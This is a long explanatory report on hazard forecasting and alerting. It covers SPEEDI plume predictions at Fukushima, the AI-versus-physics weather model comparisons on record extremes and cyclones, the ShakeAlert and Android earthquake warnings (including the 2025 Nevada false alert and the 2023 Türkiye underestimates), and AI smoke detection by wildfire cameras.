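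The release rate *Q* multiplies the whole formula, so it changes every concentration by the same factor and leaves the plume's shape and direction unchanged. An agency that does not know *Q* can set it to 1 and still predict where the plume will go, but not whether anyone there will receive a dangerous dose.

### SPEEDI at Fukushima

Japan's System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) simulated changing winds over real terrain, but the same proportionality applied. During an accident, a nuclear plant's computers were supposed to send reactor data to a government system, which would supply SPEEDI with the source term.

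This link failed at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut off its external power. According to ICANPS's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, part of the Japanese government's investigation, a device that relayed the data lost power at 2:47 p.m. It was in a building without an emergency generator. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had tried to connect it to a backup battery four months earlier, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job. The battery would have made little difference, because the government's data line failed within two hours.

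The staff who ran SPEEDI therefore assumed a release of 1 becquerel per hour, a becquerel being one radioactive decay per second. They produced a new forecast every hour from 4 p.m. that day and sent the results to the responsible agencies. None of these agencies used the hourly forecasts to plan evacuations or considered publishing them, because the forecasts did not show actual doses. The government instead ordered people to leave or stay indoors within circles around the plant:

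| Order | Where SPEEDI predicted the plume would go |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 9:23 p.m.: evacuate within 3 km | Out to sea |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m.: evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north during the afternoon |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m.: evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until the next morning |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m.: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west at first, then west to north-west from 1 p.m. until the early hours |

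On 15 March, many residents of Minamisoma left for Iitate and Kawamata, and the town of Namie moved its people to Nihonmatsu. ICANPS found that those who set out around 3 p.m. probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material.

Responsibility for SPEEDI also became unclear. On 16 March, the chief cabinet secretary assigned the evaluation of radiation measurements to the Nuclear Safety Commission, without mentioning SPEEDI. The science ministry, which had been running the system, decided that this task included SPEEDI and sent the system's two operators to the commission. The commission began using SPEEDI but did not believe it had taken over the system. The government published a first result on 23 March and the rest by 3 May.

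### Whether the forecasts could have guided the evacuation

According to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012), the science ministry argued that nobody could know how accurate SPEEDI's predictions were without information from the reactors. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino later compared these predictions with readings from monitoring posts. He was not neutral, because he worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor had developed SPEEDI.

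Chino found that the predicted plume changed direction when the real one did, usually with a delay of up to about three hours. The forecasts failed on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when there was almost no wind and radiation rose in several directions at once. Forecasts of the total material deposited over a day were more accurate than hourly ones because timing errors largely cancelled out.

Official investigations disagreed about how useful SPEEDI's predictions were. ICANPS and two other reviews concluded that the government should have used SPEEDI to plan the evacuation. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the predictions were of limited use and that the country needed better emergency monitoring instead.

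The forecasts could help people choose which direction to go, but not whether to evacuate, because that depends on the dose. Taking a different road is usually a small inconvenience, so by the cost-loss rule even an uncertain forecast can justify it.

On 12 March, a forecast of the plume's direction would have been hard to use. The predicted plume first headed out to sea, then swung south, west and north, all within about five hours. Each hourly forecast covered only the next two hours, so anyone whose journey took longer could have driven into the plume.

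On 15 March, the case for using SPEEDI was much stronger. At 2:32 a.m., the government's local emergency centre received a 24-hour forecast showing that material would move north-west that evening. At 9:00 a.m., radiation at the plant's main gate reached 11,930 microsieverts per hour, roughly as much in an hour as people normally receive from natural sources in five years. This reading showed that a serious release was probably under way and, combined with the forecast, was enough to warn people against going north-west six hours before some of them set out. The science ministry did use a prediction to send a monitoring team to that area that day.

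### Estimating the release from measurements

Once monitoring posts are working, their readings can supply the missing release rate. In the plume example, a release of 1 gram per second would give 0.03 milligrams per cubic metre at the sensor. If the sensor measures 6, the release rate must be about 200 grams per second. With several sensors, the estimate that minimises the squared error is:

*Q* = (*g*₁*c*₁ + … + *g*ₙ*c*ₙ)/(*g*₁² + … + *g*ₙ²)

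Here *c* is the measured concentration at each sensor and *g* is the concentration the model predicts there for a unit release. If the release rate changes over time, analysts have to estimate a separate rate for each period, which requires more measurements.

The result is very sensitive to the wind direction. Suppose a sensor is one kilometre from the release and the model's wind direction is wrong by only 8 degrees. The model places the sensor on the plume's centre line, but it is really 140 metres to the side, where the concentration is 14% of that on the centre line. The estimated release is then about seven times too small. It takes multiple sensors spread across the plume to reveal this mistake.

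Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began working backwards in this way around 17 March 2011, using SPEEDI and the few measurements available. By 23 March, it estimated that infants could have received high thyroid doses in areas north-west and south of the plant, beyond the evacuation zone. The government did not extend the zone immediately, because the calculation assumed that children had been outdoors 24 hours a day, but it had children tested in three municipalities in the last week of March. None exceeded the screening level. The estimate came too late to guide the first evacuations, but it showed where people might have been exposed.

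Japan's later rules are closer to the view of the parliamentary commission. Under the rules of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, founded in 2012, people within about 5 kilometres of a plant leave when the plant's condition becomes serious enough, before any release. Those between about 5 and 30 kilometres away first stay indoors, then move if measured radiation exceeds set levels. In 2014 the authority decided not to base evacuations on SPEEDI, although the government later allowed prefectures to use such predictions on their own responsibility. The new rules avoid relying on an unknown source term, but people in the outer zone may be exposed before measurements show that they should leave. Chino recommended combining forecasts with measurements from the start.

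A trained neural network can do the backward calculation almost instantly. Engineers simulate thousands of releases with different locations, rates and winds, then train the network to recover each source from the simulated sensor readings. But testing it on readings from the same simulator leaves out errors in the wind data and the dispersion model, whose effect can be large, as the 8-degree example shows. A convincing test would use a real release of harmless gas at a known rate, with only the sensors and weather data that an agency would have in an emergency.

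## Forecasting weather beyond the historical record

Flood and plume forecasts both depend on weather forecasts, many of which now come from AI models that learn from past weather. As the climate warms, more places are experiencing record heat. Several studies published in 2026 tested whether AI models can predict such records, with conflicting results.

### How a learned model steps forward

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, usually advancing the forecast a few minutes at a time. The equations do not change when a temperature breaks the record, but engineers partly tune the approximations for small-scale processes, such as clouds, to past observations.

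A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. The input is the state of the atmosphere at one moment, including the temperature, wind and pressure at different heights around the world. The output is typically the state six hours later, which becomes the input for the next step:

*x*₆ = *f*(*x*₀), *x*₁₂ = *f*(*x*₆), *x*₁₈ = *f*(*x*₁₂), …

Here *x* is the state after the given number of hours and *f* is the network. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and an error in one step carries over into the next. Most developers train the network on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that goes back to the mid-20th century. They adjust the network until its predictions are as close as possible to the states that follow in ERA5.

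Once trained, AI weather models are fast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) produced a 15-day forecast in about a minute with one model and half an hour with another, using graphics processors instead of a supercomputer. This speed makes it easier to run many forecasts of the same situation.

### A test on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. The researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. Any later value beyond these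 limits counted as a record, so an unusually warm January day could qualify.

The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events was much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if a soft cap kept each forecast near the most extreme value in the training data.

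Choosing cases by their outcome can distort such a comparison. If a test includes only days with record heat, a model that predicts record heat every day will do well, because the test leaves out its false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using only cases where HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had both predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors. However, this sample was much smaller, covered only one AI model and left out every record that GraphCast had failed to predict.

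They also raised and lowered all the forecasts to see how precision changed with recall. Raising forecasts that are too mild partly compensates for the error, because it turns some near misses into warnings. HRES still had higher precision at the same recall.

### What averaging explains

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was between different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts an average of the possible outcomes, as with the storm that might arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday, whereas HRES simulates one of them.

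Suppose the local temperature record is 40°C, and tomorrow there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 36°C. Training favours a forecast of the average, 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.2°C, although that temperature will not occur and the forecast does not show that a record is possible. In an ensemble of 50 forecasts, about ten would show 42°C. An emergency manager could then act on the 20% chance, although officials who wait for certainty would not.

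Averaging also makes errors larger for more extreme records. If the average is 37.2°C, the forecast is 2.8 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 40°C and 4.8 degrees too low when it reaches 42°C. This happens even if the model has estimated the probabilities perfectly, so the pattern Zhang and colleagues found does not prove a cap.

But averaging cannot explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. Suppose a physics-based run shows 42°C one time in five and 36°C the other four. On days when the temperature really reaches 42°C, the run's root-mean-square error is 5.4 degrees, while a forecast of the average, 37.2°C, is off by only 4.8. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information about those days or a tendency to predict extremes too often.

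Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, provide evidence of such a tendency for heat. Zhang was also the lead author of the earlier study. This time the researchers used forecasts from 2022, one to ten days ahead, and replaced Fuxi with Microsoft's Aurora:

| | Heat records: recall | Heat records: precision | Wind records: recall | Wind records: precision |
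|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53% | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 9% | 32% |
| Aurora | 27% | 71% | 10% | 64% |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 4% | 24% |

For every 100 heat records, HRES predicted 152, of which 53 were correct. Aurora predicted 38, of which 27 were correct. Using HRES instead of Aurora would mean 114 more warnings, including 26 more correct ones. By the cost-loss rule, HRES is better if a precaution costs less than about 23% of the loss it averts, and Aurora is better if the precaution costs more.

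HRES predicted about the right number of wind records, so overprediction does not explain its higher recall for wind. HRES has a finer grid than the AI models, which may help it forecast strong winds. It probably also had a slight advantage because the reference data came from ECMWF's own physics-based system.

The ranking changed with the scoring method. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record occurred. At longer lead times, it did worst under a score that also counted false alarms and penalised them more heavily than misses. In a further analysis, all the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had the least. They differed mostly in calibration, which an agency may be able to correct using past forecasts.

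The choice of reference data also affects the results. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records forecast two days ahead, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi all had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The claim that physics-based models predict records better is therefore strongest for wind intensity.

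### Tests of ensembles

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble extrapolating, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested this for heat by comparing ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS, with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. The forecasts covered land areas in 2022, up to five days ahead.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records if it had a limited number of members, but the IFS ensemble clearly gave too little warning of them. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every IFS member predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead.

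Much of this gap is fairly easy to close. Wessel and colleagues used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to correct the average and spread of the IFS ensemble in each grid cell, much as weather services do. After this correction, only 9–16% of the records were above every member. The corrected ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, whereas WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number. For forecasts three days ahead, the correction improved the raw IFS ensemble's score for predicting records by 14%, and WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the raw ensemble's.

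The AI models' advantage was smaller at weather stations. At 5,778 stations, 62–63% of records were above all the IFS members and 50–52% were above all the members of the AI ensembles. A grid cell averages over an area, so any of these ensembles can miss a local peak. The main results used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the comparison was less clear with ERA5. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 records and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

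The study covers only heat and only one year. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble, so the gap may have changed.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also used forecasts from 2022, but they included cold and wind records as well as heat and tested four AI ensembles. Measured against ERA5, three of the ensembles scored better than IFS on all three kinds of record, from two to ten days ahead. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored better than IFS on temperature but worse on wind. For winds far above the old records, two of the three better ensembles lost their advantage at long lead times.

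These scores cover all cases, including those without a record. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability to extremes that did not happen. When records did occur, its error was 3% larger than that of IFS. The error was 18% larger for records that exceeded the old one by a very wide margin, though there were only 28 such cases. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but they do not improve the forecast when an unprecedented heatwave occurs. WeatherNext 2 did better on extreme cold, where its error on the most severe records was about half that of IFS.

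Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles also had smaller errors on the heat records themselves. The two studies used different grids, reference data and periods for defining a record, so it isn't clear which result a forecaster should expect in another year.

### Tropical cyclones

In the most direct test of extrapolation, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they trained separate versions of the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and others lacked them only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

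The version trained without any strong storms could not predict cyclones stronger than those in its training data, according to a summary by the research group, envfluids. Versions trained without strong storms from just one region showed some ability to learn from storms elsewhere. Such learning may also explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can handle a local record if the event resembles past extremes in other regions.

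Averaging cannot explain the difference between the versions, because Sun and colleagues changed only the training data. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an agency that checked only the usual accuracy scores would have missed the problem. However, the experiment used one older model that gives a single forecast, and nobody has yet shown that newer ensembles fail the same way.

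Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer ensembles on storms from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map, then checked how much probability the map assigned to the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, outperformed IFS on about 90% of 41 storms. It was also better at predicting where the strongest winds and lowest pressures would be.

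The test covered only storms that formed, so it did not measure false alarms. The researchers left out 12 of the 53 storms because at least one ensemble had too few members with a trackable storm. They cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles.

FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds, while IFS was closer to the reference. This may be partly because the AI models were trained on ERA5, in which cyclones are too weak. Developers then adjusted both models on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but the predicted storms still resembled those in ERA5. Both AI ensembles also gave inaccurate estimates of their forecast uncertainty.

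Google DeepMind has tried to correct the weak winds by adding a database of observed cyclones to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based hurricane model. Its grid is much coarser than HAFS's, so a coarse grid does not necessarily prevent a model from predicting strong winds.

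Good average accuracy in predicting cyclone tracks can also hide rare failures, such as a missed turn, which may be the only error that matters to a coastal town. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

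### Which results apply to which hazard

| Hazard | Single AI forecast | AI ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Record heat | Predicts too few records; its rank against HRES depends on the score and reference data | Better than IFS overall in 2022, but not always on the records themselves |
| Record cold | Same as for heat | Usually better than IFS in 2022 |
| Record wind | Less accurate than HRES on intensity | Mixed, especially far beyond the old record |
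| Cyclone track | Better on average, worse on sudden turns | Better than IFS for most storms in 2025 |
| Cyclone peak wind | Too weak if the training data lack strong storms | Too weak in general models; better with added cyclone data |

Most of these comparisons are with ECMWF's models, so they do not show whether AI would beat a national agency's own high-resolution forecast. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions, and the Wessel and Van Velthoven teams did not test it either. The findings on heat therefore give little indication of how well AI forecasts the extreme rain that causes river floods. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 studies, found only a handful that explicitly dealt with record-breaking events.

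### How forecasting agencies use the models

The US National Hurricane Center tested AI models with its partners before using them in operational decisions. During the 2025 season, as forecasters gained experience, they began to use the models as guidance, according to a National Weather Service interview with Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science operations officer. The centre's forecasters still issue the official forecast, so the models serve as decision support.

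Google DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts in that first season, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting AI emerges as top hurricane model in 2025* (2026). Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the model also had the best intensity forecasts for most lead times, with the centre's official forecast second and the global physics-based models last. In 2026, up to 6 September, its track forecasts were better than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

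Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. In slides, NOAA rated Google DeepMind's track forecasts for the storm as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones from its own hurricane centre, and well ahead of those from every other individual model. The official track forecast made four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles.

Hurricane intensity remained difficult to forecast. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, and the official intensity forecasts were less accurate because storms strengthened so quickly, according to CIRA's summary of the centre's verification report. CIRA is a research institute at Colorado State University.

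ECMWF made its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, operational in 2025. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, told Carbon Brief that some other large forecasting centres also use AI alongside physics-based models (Tandon, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, 2026). He also pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had tested an older generation of AI models. Erich Fischer, a co-author of that study, called its results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

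Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel. Most AI models could not work alone, because they start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system produces. If that estimate is wrong, both forecasts may be wrong in the same way. Consulting several AI models adds less protection than it might seem to, because the three that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to make errors on the same events.

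## Earthquake and wildfire alerts, and the time available to check them

Hurricane forecasters have hours to compare models before they issue a warning. People near an earthquake's epicentre have seconds before strong shaking arrives, and even distant cities have only a minute or two. Earthquake systems therefore alert the public automatically. Fire agencies that use cameras to look for smoke usually have a few minutes to check what the software has found.

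### How an earthquake warning works

Earthquake early warning relies on the difference in speed between two kinds of wave that leave the epicentre together, so it does not predict earthquakes. P waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second and do little damage. S waves shake the ground much harder but travel at only about 3.5 kilometres per second, and an electronic message travels faster than either.

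ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington, relies mainly on an algorithm called EPIC for its first estimates. ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms and Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, explain the steps:

1. EPIC compares the latest ground motion at each station with the station's longer-term average, and a sudden jump counts as a trigger. EPIC declares an earthquake when at least four stations, and at least 40% of those nearby, have triggered.
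2. It tests possible epicentres on a grid to find the one that best fits the triggers. It then estimates the magnitude from how far the ground has moved, using no more than about four seconds of data from each station.
3. Other formulas use the magnitude and location to predict the intensity of shaking in each area. On the Modified Mercalli scale, 3 is weak, 5 is moderate and 7 is very strong.
4. If the estimates exceed set thresholds, ShakeAlert publishes a message. Phone apps and the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts pass it on to the public, and other subscribers use it to slow trains or close valves.

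A second algorithm, FinDer, compares the pattern of shaking with stored templates to estimate the length of the rupture. A third uses satellite positioning to measure earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

These are conventional algorithms. Seismologists fitted some of the formulas to past earthquakes, but they wrote the detection rules themselves. Google's Android system works similarly, using phones that are stationary and plugged in. The wildfire cameras use a model that learned from past images to recognise smoke.

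### Why nobody can review the alert

The warning time at a given place is:

*W* = *d*/3.5 − *a* − *m*

Here *d* is the distance from the epicentre in kilometres, *a* is the time the system takes to issue an alert and *m* is the time the message takes to reach a phone. The formula does not include the earthquake's depth.

A magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Boulder Creek, California, in April 2026 provides realistic values. According to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Advisory Board Meeting* (2026), slides from the state's emergency office, ShakeAlert issued its first message after 4.9 seconds, and the MyShake app took another 2.1 seconds to reach the first phone. At 100 kilometres, the S waves would arrive after 28.6 seconds, so the warning would be 28.6 − 4.9 − 2.1 = 21.6 seconds. The table adds a person who takes ten seconds to approve each alert:

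| Distance from epicentre | S waves arrive after | Warning without review | Warning with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5.7 s | None (1 s late) | None (11 s late) |
| 50 km | 14.3 s | 7 s | None (3 s late) |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 22 s | 12 s |
| 150 km | 42.9 s | 36 s | 26 s |

A person would probably need more than ten seconds to notice the alert, compare readings from several stations and decide. Even a ten-second delay would increase the radius of the area that gets no warning from about 25 to 60 kilometres, making the area almost six times as large. Shaking is usually strongest there. People take a median of nine seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, so those 50 kilometres from the earthquake have too little time even if nobody reviews the alert first.

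Most phones also receive the alert later than the first phone does. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports that phone apps generally delivered alerts within five seconds, but that Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started.

### The earthquake that did not happen

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. ShakeAlert's automatic summary (2025) predicted that moderate shaking would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message and that light shaking would reach Reno after about 12. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts with instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, New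 York Times).

USGS soon cancelled the alert, but nobody could have cancelled it before people in Carson City had to act. In KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, officials said that at least four stations had detected ground motion. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, gave a different explanation. The software had used data from five stations, and their readings had three separate causes:

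- Three stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres had malfunctioned.
- One station had a faulty seismometer.
- One station, in a city, picked up local noise. Such noise is common but rarely strong enough to cause concern.

Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, had earlier told the New York Times that a faulty power system at one station played a part. Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist at Berkeley, said the power fault had disrupted data transmission and that the software should have discarded the bad data.

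The four-station rule protects well against independent faults. If each of four neighbouring stations has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in a given ten seconds, the chance of all four triggering together is 1 in a trillion. But if three of the stations share a communications link that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing false triggers at all three, only the fourth has to trigger by itself. The chance of a false alert is then about 1 in 100 million, or 10,000 times higher. Making each seismometer ten times as reliable would cut the chance of four independent false triggers by a factor of 10,000, but the chance of a false alert through the shared link by a factor of only 10.

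Engineers could count all the stations on one link as a single station. In December, this rule would have left three independent sources, one fewer than an alert requires. But if most stations in an area use the same link, the rule could delay or block the warning of a real earthquake there.

USGS described its analysis as preliminary and said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping detection extremely fast. Operators had already disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert during the investigation, which made another false alert less likely but left fewer stations to detect a real earthquake.

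### ShakeAlert's record

False alerts of this kind are rare. Robert de Groot of USGS told KQED that this was the first alert ShakeAlert had delivered for something that was not an earthquake. MyShake had sent more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

Missed and badly located earthquakes are more common. Marty, in *CEEWS*, a presentation on California's warning system, counts 106 correct alerts, three false ones and eight missed earthquakes from October 2019 to August 2024, a precision of 97% and a recall of 93%. All three "false" alerts were for real earthquakes that the system had located badly. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, studied the whole West Coast up to September 2023 and found that 94 of the 95 events the system created at magnitude 4.5 or above came from real earthquakes. Most of the missed and badly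 located earthquakes were at the edges of the network, where there are few stations on one side of the epicentre.

The Congressional Research Service gives a less favourable count for the same period, with 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes, of which seven were mislocated and five underestimated. Because all these figures count earthquakes rather than people, an alert can count as correct even if it reached everyone near the epicentre too late.

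### The Android alerts in Türkiye

The failure in Türkiye on 6 February 2023 was far more serious. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., when many people were asleep, and a second large one followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's alert system was running, and more than 70% of phones in the country used Android.

Android has two levels of alert. "Take Action" fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is set to Do Not Disturb. "Be Aware", for weaker shaking, is an ordinary notification. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google's system estimated the first earthquake at only 4.5 to 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. The system consequently predicted strong shaking in far too small an area:

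| | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake | 469 | About 500,000 |
| Second earthquake | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, simulated later with a revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

About 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received the stronger alert, some of them 35 seconds before the shaking. The system sent about one such alert for every 21,000 of these people.

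Google had told the BBC in 2023 that the system "performed well", while Eos had complained that outsiders could not tell which part of it had failed. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in Science by Google's researchers (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), explained that the system had detected the earthquake but its algorithms had badly underestimated the magnitude.

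The simulation is weak evidence that the revised algorithm would work next time, because Google changed the algorithm after studying this earthquake and then tested it on the same one. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) provides better evidence of general improvement, reporting that the median error in the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. But most earthquakes are small, so the median error could fall even if estimates for the largest ones did not improve.

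### A second test in Türkiye

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara tested the improved system in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google employees, reports that phones detected the earthquake after 5.3 seconds and that the system alerted more than 16 million users. It also reports a precision of 99% and that 90% of people in the area with at least weak shaking could have received a timely alert.

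Those figures are for Be Aware alerts. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking, but only 117,000 of them (1%) could have received a Take Action alert, and it would have arrived 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking began. The system's highest magnitude estimate, about 6.0, was only slightly too low, but that was enough to leave most of the people affected outside the predicted area of moderate shaking.

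Most of them did receive the quieter alert. The earthquake happened at lunchtime, when people were likely to notice the alert, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night most of these notifications would not have woken anyone. The 90% figure also counts residents as warned if their area received an alert in time, whether or not they had an Android phone. Among the 67,056 users who answered a survey, only 50.5% said the alert came before the shaking, and the share was lower near the epicentre. Users chose whether to respond, so the survey does not give a reliable estimate either.

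### Alerting more people to miss fewer

One way to compensate for underestimated magnitudes is to alert people who are likely to feel only weak shaking. Marcou and colleagues tested this by running recordings of the 2023 earthquakes from Turkish seismometers through EPIC and simulating delivery by MyShake. EPIC issued its first alert for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake after 4.6 seconds. Its estimate never exceeded 6.7, partly because it uses only a few seconds of data from each station and the fault was still breaking. The threshold for sending an alert therefore made a large difference:

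| Minimum predicted shaking for an alert | People with very strong shaking who got no alert | People with moderate shaking who got no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weak) | Almost none | Almost none |
| 4 (light) | Almost none | Over 80% |
| 5 (moderate) | 52% | All |

Antakya, where the shaking was violent, would have had roughly half a minute of warning at either of the lower thresholds and none at the highest. The results were worse for the second earthquake. Fewer stations were nearby, so the first alert took 10.4 seconds, and about 30% of the people who experienced severe shaking would have received it too late.

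With a low threshold, many more people get alerts for shaking they barely feel, and some may then ignore later alerts. For someone at home, the cost-loss rule still favours a low threshold, because taking cover requires little effort. For equipment, the balance depends on the machine. Cal OES presented estimates for Los Angeles International Airport in which the benefit of using alerts to shut off gas automatically would be 17 times the cost, but the benefit of stopping the lifts would be only a fifth of the cost. An operator can therefore reasonably connect alerts to some machines and not others.

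Waiting for more data reduces false alerts and errors in magnitude, but each second of delay adds 3.5 kilometres to the radius of the area that gets no warning. ShakeAlert therefore delays alerts only for distant users. For the first five seconds, it alerts nobody more than 100 kilometres from the epicentre, and it then uses its latest estimate to set the wider area.

This five-second delay did not stop the December alert from reaching San Francisco. In a real earthquake, P waves travel another 30 kilometres in that time and normally trigger more stations. ShakeAlert could require these new triggers before widening an alert. That might have kept the false alert local, but it could also hold back a real warning where stations are sparse.

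### Wildfire cameras

A wildfire alert leaves time for a person to check it. ALERTCalifornia says its model was trained on its camera archive to distinguish smoke from other particles in the air. When the model flags smoke, a trained person checks the image and decides whether to send a crew, so the software is decision support.

During the first trial, a text message about a confirmed anomaly in San Diego County woke Scott Slumpff, a battalion chief at CAL FIRE, shortly before 3 a.m., and crews were on their way within minutes (Los Angeles Times, *Can AI fight wildfires*, 2023). Slumpff told CBS News about a detection in which the camera had stopped turning and zoomed in on the anomaly. He confirmed it was a fire, and the crew kept it to a patch ten feet across.

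This check takes little time compared with the lead the system can give. Microsoft reports that the system has spotted a fire as much as two and a half hours before the first emergency call, and a three-minute check would use 2% of that lead. That is the best case, however, and on a dry, windy day a fire can spread a long way in three minutes. In an earthquake, a ten-second check would use nearly half the warning time at 100 kilometres and all of it at 50 kilometres.

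The network has grown since the trial to 1,260 cameras, 915 of which have automatic smoke detection, according to StateScoop. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*, an official says that the system sent alerts for 3,600 fires in 2025 and that over half of these alerts came before any emergency call, which means the software was no faster than the public for up to half of the fires.

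These figures are not enough to calculate precision or recall, because they leave out false alarms and the fires the cameras never detected. A fire behind a ridge, or in front of one of the 345 cameras without detection software, would not be among the 3,600.

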